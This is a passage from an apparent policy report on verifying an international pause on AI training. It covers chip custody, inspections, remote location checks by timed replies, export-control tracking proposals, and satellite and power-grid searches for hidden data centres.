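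Chips are harder to detect at an exit than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors can sometimes find them inside a closed container, although shielding makes this harder. A chip that is switched off emits no radiation, heat or radio signal. Inspectors could attach electronic tags to the chips, but the host could remove a tag and leave it in the rack while taking the chip away.

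The number of chips adds to the difficulty. The example building alone holds 100,000, about four times the number of seals the IAEA verified in all of 2025. Inspectors cannot give each chip its own seal and camera, so they have to protect racks and halls instead.

Portal monitoring is simpler at a site that has been shut down. Votkinsk was a working factory that had to keep shipping missiles, so inspectors had to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones. No computing equipment needs to leave a dark data centre. The agreement could forbid all electronics from leaving without approval, close most of the exits and limit the number of staff. An inspector who found even one unapproved server in a departing van could then stop it without first identifying the chips.

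### Resident inspectors

When a sensor raises an alarm, inspectors have to find out what caused it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In 12 hours, 50 crews working at the middle rate could remove 1,200 servers holding 9,600 chips. The crews would have even more time if the inspectors first had to fly to that airport.

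Inspectors who live beside the site could reach the hall in minutes. They could also replace seals at random, search vehicles and notice changes that sensors would miss, such as a new loading bay. If crews came to remove the chips, the inspectors would alert the other parties before the chips were running again, and would not have to stop the crews by force.

Such a presence needs many people. Thirty inspectors at one site for a year would spend 10,950 days in the field, about three-quarters of the 14,302 days the IAEA spent on verification worldwide in 2023. This staffing is easier to justify for a few buildings with 100,000 chips each than for hundreds of small ones, which is a practical reason for the draft's rule that states must gather their chips into fewer facilities if the technical body asks.

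Resident inspectors can fail too, because they get bored when nothing happens for months and the host has time to bribe or threaten them. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, lists recognising and reducing the insider threat among the practical ways to improve nuclear safeguards. If inspectors work in pairs, as they did at Votkinsk, a host has to corrupt at least two people. Rotating the staff and mixing nationalities would make that harder still.

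### Recounts that the host cannot predict

A recount works even if the seals or cameras failed, and it can be quick. If a fifth of the servers were missing, opening 14 at random would have a 95% chance of revealing the shortage, as in the baseline inspection. The difficulty is that inspectors must arrive while the chips are away.

Suppose the inspectors decide each morning, by a random draw, whether to do a recount. If the probability is *p* each day and the chips are away for *d* days, the chance that no recount takes place during the absence is:

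P(no recount) = (1 − *p*)ᵈ

For the four-day removal, if recounts averaged one a month (*p* = 1/30), there would be only a 13% chance of one happening while the chips were gone. That chance would rise to 46% with an average of one recount a week, and to 94% with one every two days. If the chips were gone for 30 days, an average of one recount a week would give a 99% chance.

Random recounts are therefore weak protection against a short removal unless they are very frequent. Travelling teams could not keep up that pace for long, but resident inspectors could open 14 servers every other day. The host should also get no useful warning, because with a day's notice it could return many of the chips or prepare an excuse, such as a locked hall or a missing escort.

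### Moving and destroying chips lawfully

Custody rules must allow some movement, because a host may need to close a building or merge two sites. The draft from Scher and colleagues distinguishes such moves from diversions by requiring 14 days' notice, the technical body's approval and a chance for inspectors to watch. For an international move, the sending and receiving states must also coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

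The draft does not specify the procedure for the day of a move. For a lawful move of 100 servers, inspectors could check the serial numbers, seal the lorries, travel with them and check the numbers again on arrival. The register should show the chips as in transit until the second check, so that neither site can claim them in a count. Under these rules, moving a lorry full of servers without announcing it is itself a violation, so the verifier does not have to prove where the lorry was going.

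The exception for emergencies is the weak point. If a fire or flood threatens the building, the host may move the chips first and notify the technical body "as soon as practicable". The body then checks that the transfer happened as the host reported. A host cannot give 14 days' notice of a real flood, but it could use a false alarm as cover for removing 20,000 chips. Inspectors should compare the departure and arrival times with the length of the journey, and recount the chips at both ends. If chips arrive two days late on a five-hour journey, the delay is long enough for them to have exceeded the training limit at a prepared site.

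Broken chips need custody too, because the draft counts them as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The destruction must follow an approved method, and the host may not salvage or sell parts without permission. Without the salvage rule, the host could take good chips from a server that failed because of one faulty part and use them elsewhere.

During a shutdown, the simplest policy is to leave broken chips where they are. Nobody needs to repair a machine that must stay off. Chips without power should rarely fail, so a host that reported hundreds of failures a month would need to explain them. If the host wants to dispose of broken chips, it can keep them in a sealed room inside the monitored perimeter until inspectors come to watch them being destroyed.

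### After a broken seal or a camera gap

Seals sometimes break because a technician catches a cable, and cameras fail without anyone's help. The verifier needs a routine for such events that neither assumes cheating nor lets the host use "malfunction" as an all-purpose excuse. It could work as follows:

1. Establish the length of the gap. It runs from the last good evidence to the moment when the evidence resumes. For a plain seal, that may be the whole time since the last visit.
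2. Estimate the largest possible loss. At the rate of 50 crews, 100 servers an hour could leave, so a two-hour failure of the cameras could hide the removal of 1,600 chips.
3. Check the measures that kept working. If the portal was staffed throughout and its searches were reliable, the chips may have moved within the building but should not have left it.
4. Recount the affected area, with a sample large enough to detect the possible loss. If the crews could have taken 200 of the building's 12,500 servers, inspectors would need to open about 185 at random for 95% confidence.
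5. Replace the seal or camera, send the old one for examination and record the gap.

If the failure affected only one hall, the inspectors can limit the recount to that hall and open fewer servers. If every seal and camera failed, or the host expelled the inspectors, they have to repeat the baseline inspection. Repeated small gaps also matter, because a host could remove a few hundred chips during each one.

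A long gap in inspections can leave material unaccounted for, as it has in Iran. Before the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, the country had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much had survived or where it was. The agency's chief said that inspectors would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. If a seal was intact, inspectors might not have to start again with that part of the stock, even after months without access.

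In a January 2026 letter, the IAEA (2026) warned that unless Iran provided declarations and let inspectors verify them, the agency would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. In saying this, the agency was not accusing Iran of diverting any. A verifier locked out of the dark building should likewise say that it cannot conclude that nobody has diverted the chips inside.

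Once inspectors return, a successful recount with identity checks confirms that the declared chips are in the building, and new seals can show whether they stay there. But the recount cannot show where the chips were while the inspectors were away. Unlike uranium, which cannot be made into a bomb and then returned to its store unchanged, chips can return unchanged after training a forbidden model, and the host can keep the model on a disk.

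The uncertainty matters more the longer the gap lasts. On the assumptions used here, two days would be too short to move 20,000 chips, train a model up to the limit and return them. Two weeks would leave enough time to train a model to nearly eight times the limit, and no recount afterwards could rule that out.

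## Checking chip location from a distance

Seals, cameras and resident inspectors only work if the host lets people and equipment into the building. A running chip can give some evidence of its location without that access, by answering a message so quickly that it can't be far away. This is called *ping-based location verification*, after the short test messages, or pings, that computers send each other. Most proposals for using it on AI chips aim to catch smuggling, where the chips are running and the verifier wants to know which country they are in. A shutdown is different because the chips are off, and the verifier wants to know whether they are still in a particular building.

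### How a timed reply limits the distance

The verifier needs *landmarks*, which are trusted servers at known places. One check of one chip works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature matches the chip in the register.
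4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, as in the baseline identity check, or the host could replay saved replies from a computer next to the landmark.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If it moves at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives:

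200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Radio links can be faster than fibre because their signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. A cautious verifier should use the higher figure, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

The measured time also includes delays from detours in the cable, queues in network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign, all of which make the chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a chip is 300 kilometres from the landmark, the cable between them is 450 kilometres long, and the equipment adds 1 millisecond. The reply takes 5.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 550 kilometres of the landmark.

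A deliberate delay has the same effect. A host can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so it can't make a distant chip look near. Sending the messages through a proxy or a virtual private network doesn't help either, because the detour takes time. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a delayed reply could expand the possible area to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

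Using several landmarks can narrow the area where the chip could be. Suppose two landmarks are 1,200 kilometres apart, and their timings put the chip within 1,000 kilometres of one and 400 kilometres of the other. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area about 200 kilometres wide and 620 kilometres long. If the host delayed the reply to the nearer landmark by 6 milliseconds, its circle would grow to a radius of 1,000 kilometres. The overlap would be much larger, but the chip would still be inside it.

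That protection depends on treating each timing as a limit on how far away the chip can be. Some geolocation programs instead estimate the most likely distance from each landmark. A host could mislead such a program by delaying some replies more than others, which would shift the estimated location towards a place the host chose.

### Precision on the ordinary internet

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed timing a chip's replies as the most promising remote check. A later outline with the same title describes how to run such a system. The operator rents cloud servers as landmarks, which ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local internet. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, the one least slowed by traffic. The system repeats the measurements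 over hours or days before it flags a chip as suspicious.

The landmarks' practice measurements allow a tighter limit on the chip's distance than the speed of light does, because ordinary internet traffic is slower. The outline proposes a curve that holds for about 95% of the practice measurements. If traffic in a region rarely covers more than 600 kilometres in a 10-millisecond round trip, the curve would put a chip that replies in that time within 600 kilometres of the landmark.

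A host could break that limit with *dark fibre*, cable that it controls and doesn't share with other users. IAPS warns that signals there avoid the usual congestion and detours, so a chip could reply from nearly 1,000 kilometres away in the same 10 milliseconds. According to the outline, this attack is expensive and other network checks could detect it. The cost and risk of detection may deter a smuggler, but a state with 100,000 AI chips can afford a private cable, so a treaty verifier should rely on the physical limit.

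Published experiments have located machines to within about 100 kilometres under normal conditions. Kohls and Diaz did this in Europe, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers, and another team achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Errors of that size usually leave no doubt about which country a machine is in, except near a border.

Finding the right building is far more demanding. A chip 1 kilometre away adds 2 kilometres to the signal's journey:

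2 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.00001 s, or 10 microseconds

To locate a chip to within 1 kilometre, the verifier has to know all other delays to within about 10 microseconds. If the signing time alone varies by 100 microseconds, the distance is uncertain by 10 kilometres.

In the running example, the host could drive 20,000 chips to a hidden site five hours away, perhaps 350 kilometres by road. If the chips replied from there, a good network of landmarks would have a fair chance of detecting the move. It probably couldn't distinguish a hidden site 20 kilometres away from the declared building.

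### What the timing actually locates

A timed reply gives the location of whatever device signed it. If the host extracted a chip's key and copied it to a cheap device, that device could answer from the declared building while the chip ran elsewhere. The calculated distance would be correct for the device but not for the chip.

James Petrie, a specialist in hardware security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, a chip's key is on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. A state might still extract the key, so the verifier may want to combine the timed reply with the speed test or fingerprint check from the baseline inspection.

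Another weakness is that most AI chips cannot communicate directly with a landmark. An ordinary processor in the same server handles the connection and passes on the AI chip's signed messages. According to the outline, designers must stop that processor from copying the chip's credentials or using them remotely. They also need to ensure that the AI chip takes part in the timed exchange. If the chip only signs a message when the connection opens and the ordinary processor answers the pings, the timing shows the processor's location rather than the chip's. Newer products that place the two kinds of processor close together reduce this problem.

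### GPS and network clues

Satellite navigation is much more precise than timing, but a host can fake it easily. IAPS compares three kinds of remote location check:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports its position from GPS | 3–100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal |
| The chip reports nearby radio masts, Wi-Fi or network addresses | 50–500 metres in cities | The host may control or imitate these sources |
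| Landmarks time the chip's replies | 10–1,000 kilometres | The result is too coarse for most buildings |

The walls of a data centre also weaken GPS signals, so the owner would have to install an antenna outside. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer signed signals, which are harder to forge, and the outline suggests using them near borders. But a satellite receiver finds the position of its antenna. A host could keep the antenna on the declared building and send its signal by cable to chips somewhere else, and the signature would still be valid.

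Network addresses are even weaker evidence against a state, because the state can order its internet companies to assign them as it wishes. IAPS thinks GPS and network clues may be enough for checking a company that is very worried about being caught, but not an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

### A chip without power cannot reply

All of these methods require the chip to have power. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes an American proposal under which a chip would have to signal its location when it comes online. An unplugged chip sends no signal, even while a lorry is moving it.

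In an anti-smuggling system, a chip that stops reporting is a useful warning sign, because a working chip in a commercial data centre would normally be online. IAPS lists this among the signs of suspicious behaviour. To account for chips that are lawfully offline, its outline requires owners to report events such as resale and scrapping. The system therefore relies on paperwork during the period when a chip is easiest to move.

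Even a remote check that works well on running chips provides no evidence of their location once the host obeys the order to cut the power. Chips still at the declared site are off and can't reply. If the host had taken 20,000 chips to a secret site, it would keep them off the public internet, so they wouldn't reply either. The lack of replies therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the reading from the dark building.

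### Ways to locate chips during a shutdown

The verifier can either give up remote checks or allow a little electricity back into the building. These choices have different effects on the claim that the chips are idle.

| Approach | What the verifier learns | Cost to the idleness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled wake-ups | Selected chips still exist and replied from within some distance | Those chips are on for several minutes |
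| Separately powered module | The module is still in place | Some power and network equipment stays on all the time |
| Local timing server | Selected chips replied from in or near the building | The chips still have to wake up |
| Physical custody | Nobody has had an undetected chance to remove the chips | None, but the evidence depends on people, seals and cameras |

**Scheduled wake-ups** can involve little computing. Suppose the verifier chooses 14 servers at random each day and the host switches them on for ten minutes. Even if their 112 chips spent the whole time on secret work at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 9.7 × 10²¹ operations in a year, just below the 10²² at which the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues requires approval for a training run.

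If every chip were on for an hour a day, the host could reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's ban threshold, in a week. The agreement should therefore limit how many chips can be on at once, and the verifier should meter the power to the selected racks.

As at the baseline inspection, if a fifth of the servers were missing, a random sample of 14 would very probably include at least one of them. The verifier would have to name the sample at the last moment and allow only the few minutes the servers need to start. But a missing server could respond from the hidden site, so the check only works if response times can distinguish that site from the declared building.

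Wake-ups also make sealed circuit breakers harder to use. An open breaker with an intact seal is simple evidence that a rack has no power, but somebody has to visit and break the seal before the rack can start. A remotely controlled breaker would avoid the visit, but if the host could take control of it, the host could quickly restart the building.

**A separately powered security module** could respond to location checks while the main chip stayed off. Many servers already contain a small management computer that runs on standby power, but it sits on the server's main board, so the host could remove the AI chips and leave that computer behind. A security module would need its own key and a physical link to the chip that broke both visibly and electronically if anyone separated them. The H100s in the example have no such module, and adding 100,000 modules would mean opening every server.

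The modules would draw power, so the building would no longer be completely dark. If each of the 12,500 servers had one 5-watt module, the modules would draw about 63 kilowatts in total. Under Parshall's assumption that hidden computing can escape notice if it uses up to a fifth of the load around it, this could conceal about eight H100s, which is a small loss of sensitivity. The modules' need for a network connection is a larger worry, because keeping the network disconnected would otherwise make the chips harder to use.

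American officials have used a similar device that works independently of the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. A tracker with its own battery can follow chips that are switched off. This works against smugglers because they don't know which shipments contain trackers. A host, however, could search its own servers for months and remove the tracker.

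**A local timing server** improves precision. If the verifier puts its own server beside the hall, the signal doesn't cross the internet, so most of the unpredictable delay disappears. Even over the fastest possible link, a reply from a site 350 kilometres away would arrive at least 2.3 milliseconds late, and one from 20 kilometres away at least 0.13 milliseconds late. The verifier could detect both delays if it had measured the chips' normal signing times during the baseline inspection, but ruling out a building across the road would take precision of a few microseconds.

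The local server can work with the building's external connection unplugged. But someone has to guard it, because a host that moved the server and chips together would get the same short reply times at the new site. The remote check therefore depends on a sealed room or a resident inspector.

Under physical custody, the chips stay off throughout, so the verifier can make the simplest claim about idleness. The host could ping every chip once, just before the power cut, giving the verifier a dated record of which chips replied and roughly where they were. Custody measures would have to cover everything afterwards. For a single building with 100,000 chips, it is worth also waking the chips occasionally beside a guarded timing server to test whether custody has failed. These wake-ups can't replace custody, because someone could remove chips and return them between wake-ups.

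### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied location checks as a way to enforce American export controls. Their paper, *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), concludes that the checks are affordable and would help investigators, but have serious shortcomings that the public debate has largely overlooked.

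Feldgoise explained the comparison to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published the following month. The study covers five families of methods:

- physical inspections, where someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections, where the owner sends chips to an inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep records of equipment
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network clues and timed replies

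The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

To compare the two methods that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each one what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. In a companion article on costs, CSET recommends using timed replies for most checks and a small number of physical inspections to follow up on leads.

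Agreement across so many scenarios suggests that the result doesn't depend on one uncertain price or smuggling rate. But the scenarios concern export enforcement, where chips are scattered across many countries and normally running, so CSET's ranking should not be applied to a shutdown. In the example building, the chips are in one place and switched off. Timed replies would not detect missing chips in that state, while one team of inspectors could test for a shortage of 20,000 chips by opening a few servers.

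Timed replies also have limited precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about 0.3 milliseconds. The method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check would correctly place the chip in Malaysia.

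CSET also recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party operate the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. For the same reason, neither the host nor a chipmaker under its jurisdiction should control the clocks under a treaty.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its chips are. It announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor their equipment. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, audits them.

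*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence tool is free and open-source and can check the integrity of GPUs cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that a small program on the customer's server collects data about the chips. Nvidia combines this data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate the chips' location.

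Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100s in the running example are older, so they would need different software.

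That is probably achievable, because other developers have already tried timed replies on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration that used servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. It shows that the chips can send timed replies when their owners cooperate, but it doesn't test whether a state could deceive the system.

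Estimates of the cost vary with the size of the system. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher figure is less than 0.5% of the $3 billion that 100,000 H100s would have cost in 2025.

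### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 9 May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives six days later. The original version gave companies 180 days to add the verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could accept timed replies or other methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so owners might have time to prepare for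 an audit.

The Chip Security Act's prospects improved in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package. By 9 December, negotiators had included the Act in the text of the defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

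Chip companies have fought the bill mainly on feasibility and cost. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before it passed any such law. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave MIT Technology Review a different account, saying Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's report of the interview, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

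Foster's account weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, especially alongside the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software, but it is less informative about how well tracking would work. The bill allows inspections and company attestations as well as timed replies, so a company could say it can comply without promising that its chips would resist a determined state.

Other objections apply even if tracking is feasible. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that tracking would burden honest companies, create new targets for hackers and reveal little about who controls a chip, a limit that CSET also found. He also says that owners could route pings through proxies, but this would make the chips look farther away. Transformer warns that foreign buyers who distrust tracked American chips may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

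The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replies that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would not reveal its models, data or computations. This would also help with a treaty, because a host could answer pings without exposing its work.

Even if Congress passes the bill, it would be of limited use for checking a shutdown. The committee's version applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not require tracking for chips that an American company buys and keeps in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. China could not rely on the law to check an American pledge, and the United States could not rely on it to find Huawei chips in China.

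## Searching for chips outside the declared buildings

Even if inspectors keep all 100,000 declared H100s under unbroken custody, the host may own other chips that it never declared. Comparing suppliers' records with the declaration may reveal them, but so many of the world's AI chips have no traced owner that finding no mismatch is weak evidence that the host declared everything. The verifier therefore also has to look for the buildings, electricity and people that undeclared chips would need.

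### Correctness and completeness

In nuclear safeguards, a state's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A host that owns 120,000 chips and accurately lists 100,000 of them has made a correct but incomplete declaration. Inspectors can check correctness by going where the host sends them, but to check completeness they have to choose where to look and have the right to go there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, similarly lists the search for covert projects separately from checks on declared chips.

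Checking what a country declares does not show that it has declared everything, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in buildings outside their routine checks at Tuwaitha, the same research centre that the inspectors had been visiting.

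Another case soon followed in North Korea, where the agency's measurements in 1992 suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Other states supplied intelligence, including satellite images, and the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which, as Scher and colleagues note, lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. The agency now requires a state to have accepted such a protocol before it will conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For other states, it vouches at most for the material they have placed under safeguards.

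Doubts about whether a declaration is complete can also lead a verifier to suspect hidden chips that don't exist. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq believing it was hiding banned weapons, but their search afterwards found no stockpiles. Iraq had no easy way to prove that it had nothing left to declare, and a host that has declared all 100,000 of its chips would face the same difficulty.

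### How large a site has to be to stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a hidden site must be to escape outsiders' notice. Their answer depends mainly on cooling, because cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Other very large data centres and heavy industry |
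| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Shops and offices of all kinds |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

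The chiller needed to cool 1,000 chips would not look out of place on a medium-sized building, since central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space. A hundred chips need only the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43% of the country's commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about satellite and aerial images, rating them somewhat useful at 1,000 chips, but they also see no use for them at 100.

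Besides cooling equipment, analysts can look for rows of backup generators beside the main hall and substations with large transformers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes these signs for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller sites in existing buildings may lack them. A series of images can also reveal construction, but only if the host builds after the verifier starts watching.

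### A 10-megawatt line drawn from four misses

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. They base this on the cooling equipment and on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. They report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

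Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Parshall also uses the 10-megawatt threshold, but takes it from Koopmanschap and Barten, so it is not independent support. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

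A high recognition rate is also not enough for a search. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings, inspectors would have 5,900 false leads to check. Somebody also has to run the program on the right area. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, says that some are so obscure that it will find no news, rumours or database entries about them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. A capacity of 100 megawatts is ten times the supposed limit, and most of those sites' owners are presumably not trying to hide them.

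### Searching electricity records

A hidden site that draws power from the grid should appear in the utility's records, but a large load alone doesn't show that a site holds AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. If the hidden site drew only 100 kilowatts, the verifier would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary business customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no power signature that would distinguish it.

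Parshall is more optimistic, because he also considers how steady the load is. A building's *load factor* is its average power use divided by its peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor near 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that share held for the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would have about 7,000 to investigate.

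This kind of search has worked against electricity theft. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. They had about 4,000 sites at the peak, and Parshall estimates that each used about as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, used energy balances to locate the growers and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

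The load-factor test works best on a cluster with its own meter. If the cluster shares a meter with a much larger user, its steady load is hard to detect in the total. The method also needs unaltered data, and Parshall's conclusions are about a country searching its own grid. BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, but a state hiding chips may control the utility and be able to alter its records. A foreign verifier would need its own instruments on the host's network. The United States alone has about 200,000 feeder lines, the local cables that carry power from substations towards customers.

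### What deliberate concealment changes

All these size limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined host can generate its own power, disguise or relocate the cooling, and use a building where electricity use is already expected. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective against a concealed site with 100,000 chips, and as ineffective at 10,000 or fewer. They consider a hidden site of 100,000 chips difficult to achieve but can't rule one out. Their ratings are judgements rather than test results, and they say concealment needs more research.

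Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions may help with underground sites. They have to be close to the suspected place, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a data center on the seabed would be easiest to notice while ships were installing or servicing it. The draft treaty forbids deliberate concealment from satellites and other national means of surveillance, so a verifier that found a disguised site could report a violation before counting its chips.

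### "The missing chips must run somewhere"

Someone might object that the verifier doesn't need to tie the dark building to particular chips. Chips that have left the building are useless to the host until it switches them on, and then they use power and give off heat wherever they are. The verifier could look for that power use and heat instead of checking serial numbers and seals.

This argument is serious because it relies on physics instead of the host's paperwork, and it applies equally to chips the host moved and chips it never declared. How well it works depends on whether the host keeps the chips together.

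In the running example, the 20,000 missing H100s draw about 20 megawatts, or 32 with Parshall's allowance for cooling. If they are all in one place, their power draw is well above the 10-megawatt line. If the host divides them among four sites, each site draws about 5 megawatts, within the range that Clymer's test didn't cover. If the host uses twenty sites, each draws about 1 megawatt and looks like a hospital or hotel from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres.

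The effect on the verifier's confidence is easy to calculate. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the dark building left an 11% chance that 20,000 chips were running elsewhere. Suppose a national search finds nothing:

- If the search had a 90% chance of finding a single 20-megawatt site, the 11% falls to about 1%.
- If it had only a 20% chance of finding any of several small sites, the 11% falls to about 9%.

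A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against one large hidden site but weak evidence against several small ones, and the host chooses which arrangement to use.

A search may also be too slow, because the 20,000 chips need only 35 hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. By the time an analyst notices a new heat source and inspectors arrive, the host may have finished training and switched the chips off. The host could also keep the chips switched off in a warehouse until it decided to abandon the agreement, and no search for power or heat would find them there. And the chips may be in another country, where the verifier might have no right to inspect.

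Verification therefore needs both custody and searching. Good custody leaves the host with few chips to hide, so a search can concentrate on the ones the host never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip also goes straight into a monitored facility, the verifier only has to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began.

### What splitting costs the host

Dividing the chips among sites makes training less efficient because the sites must exchange updates over slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a hypothetical 30% penalty for a run split among 20 data centres, which would lengthen the 35 hours to about 46.

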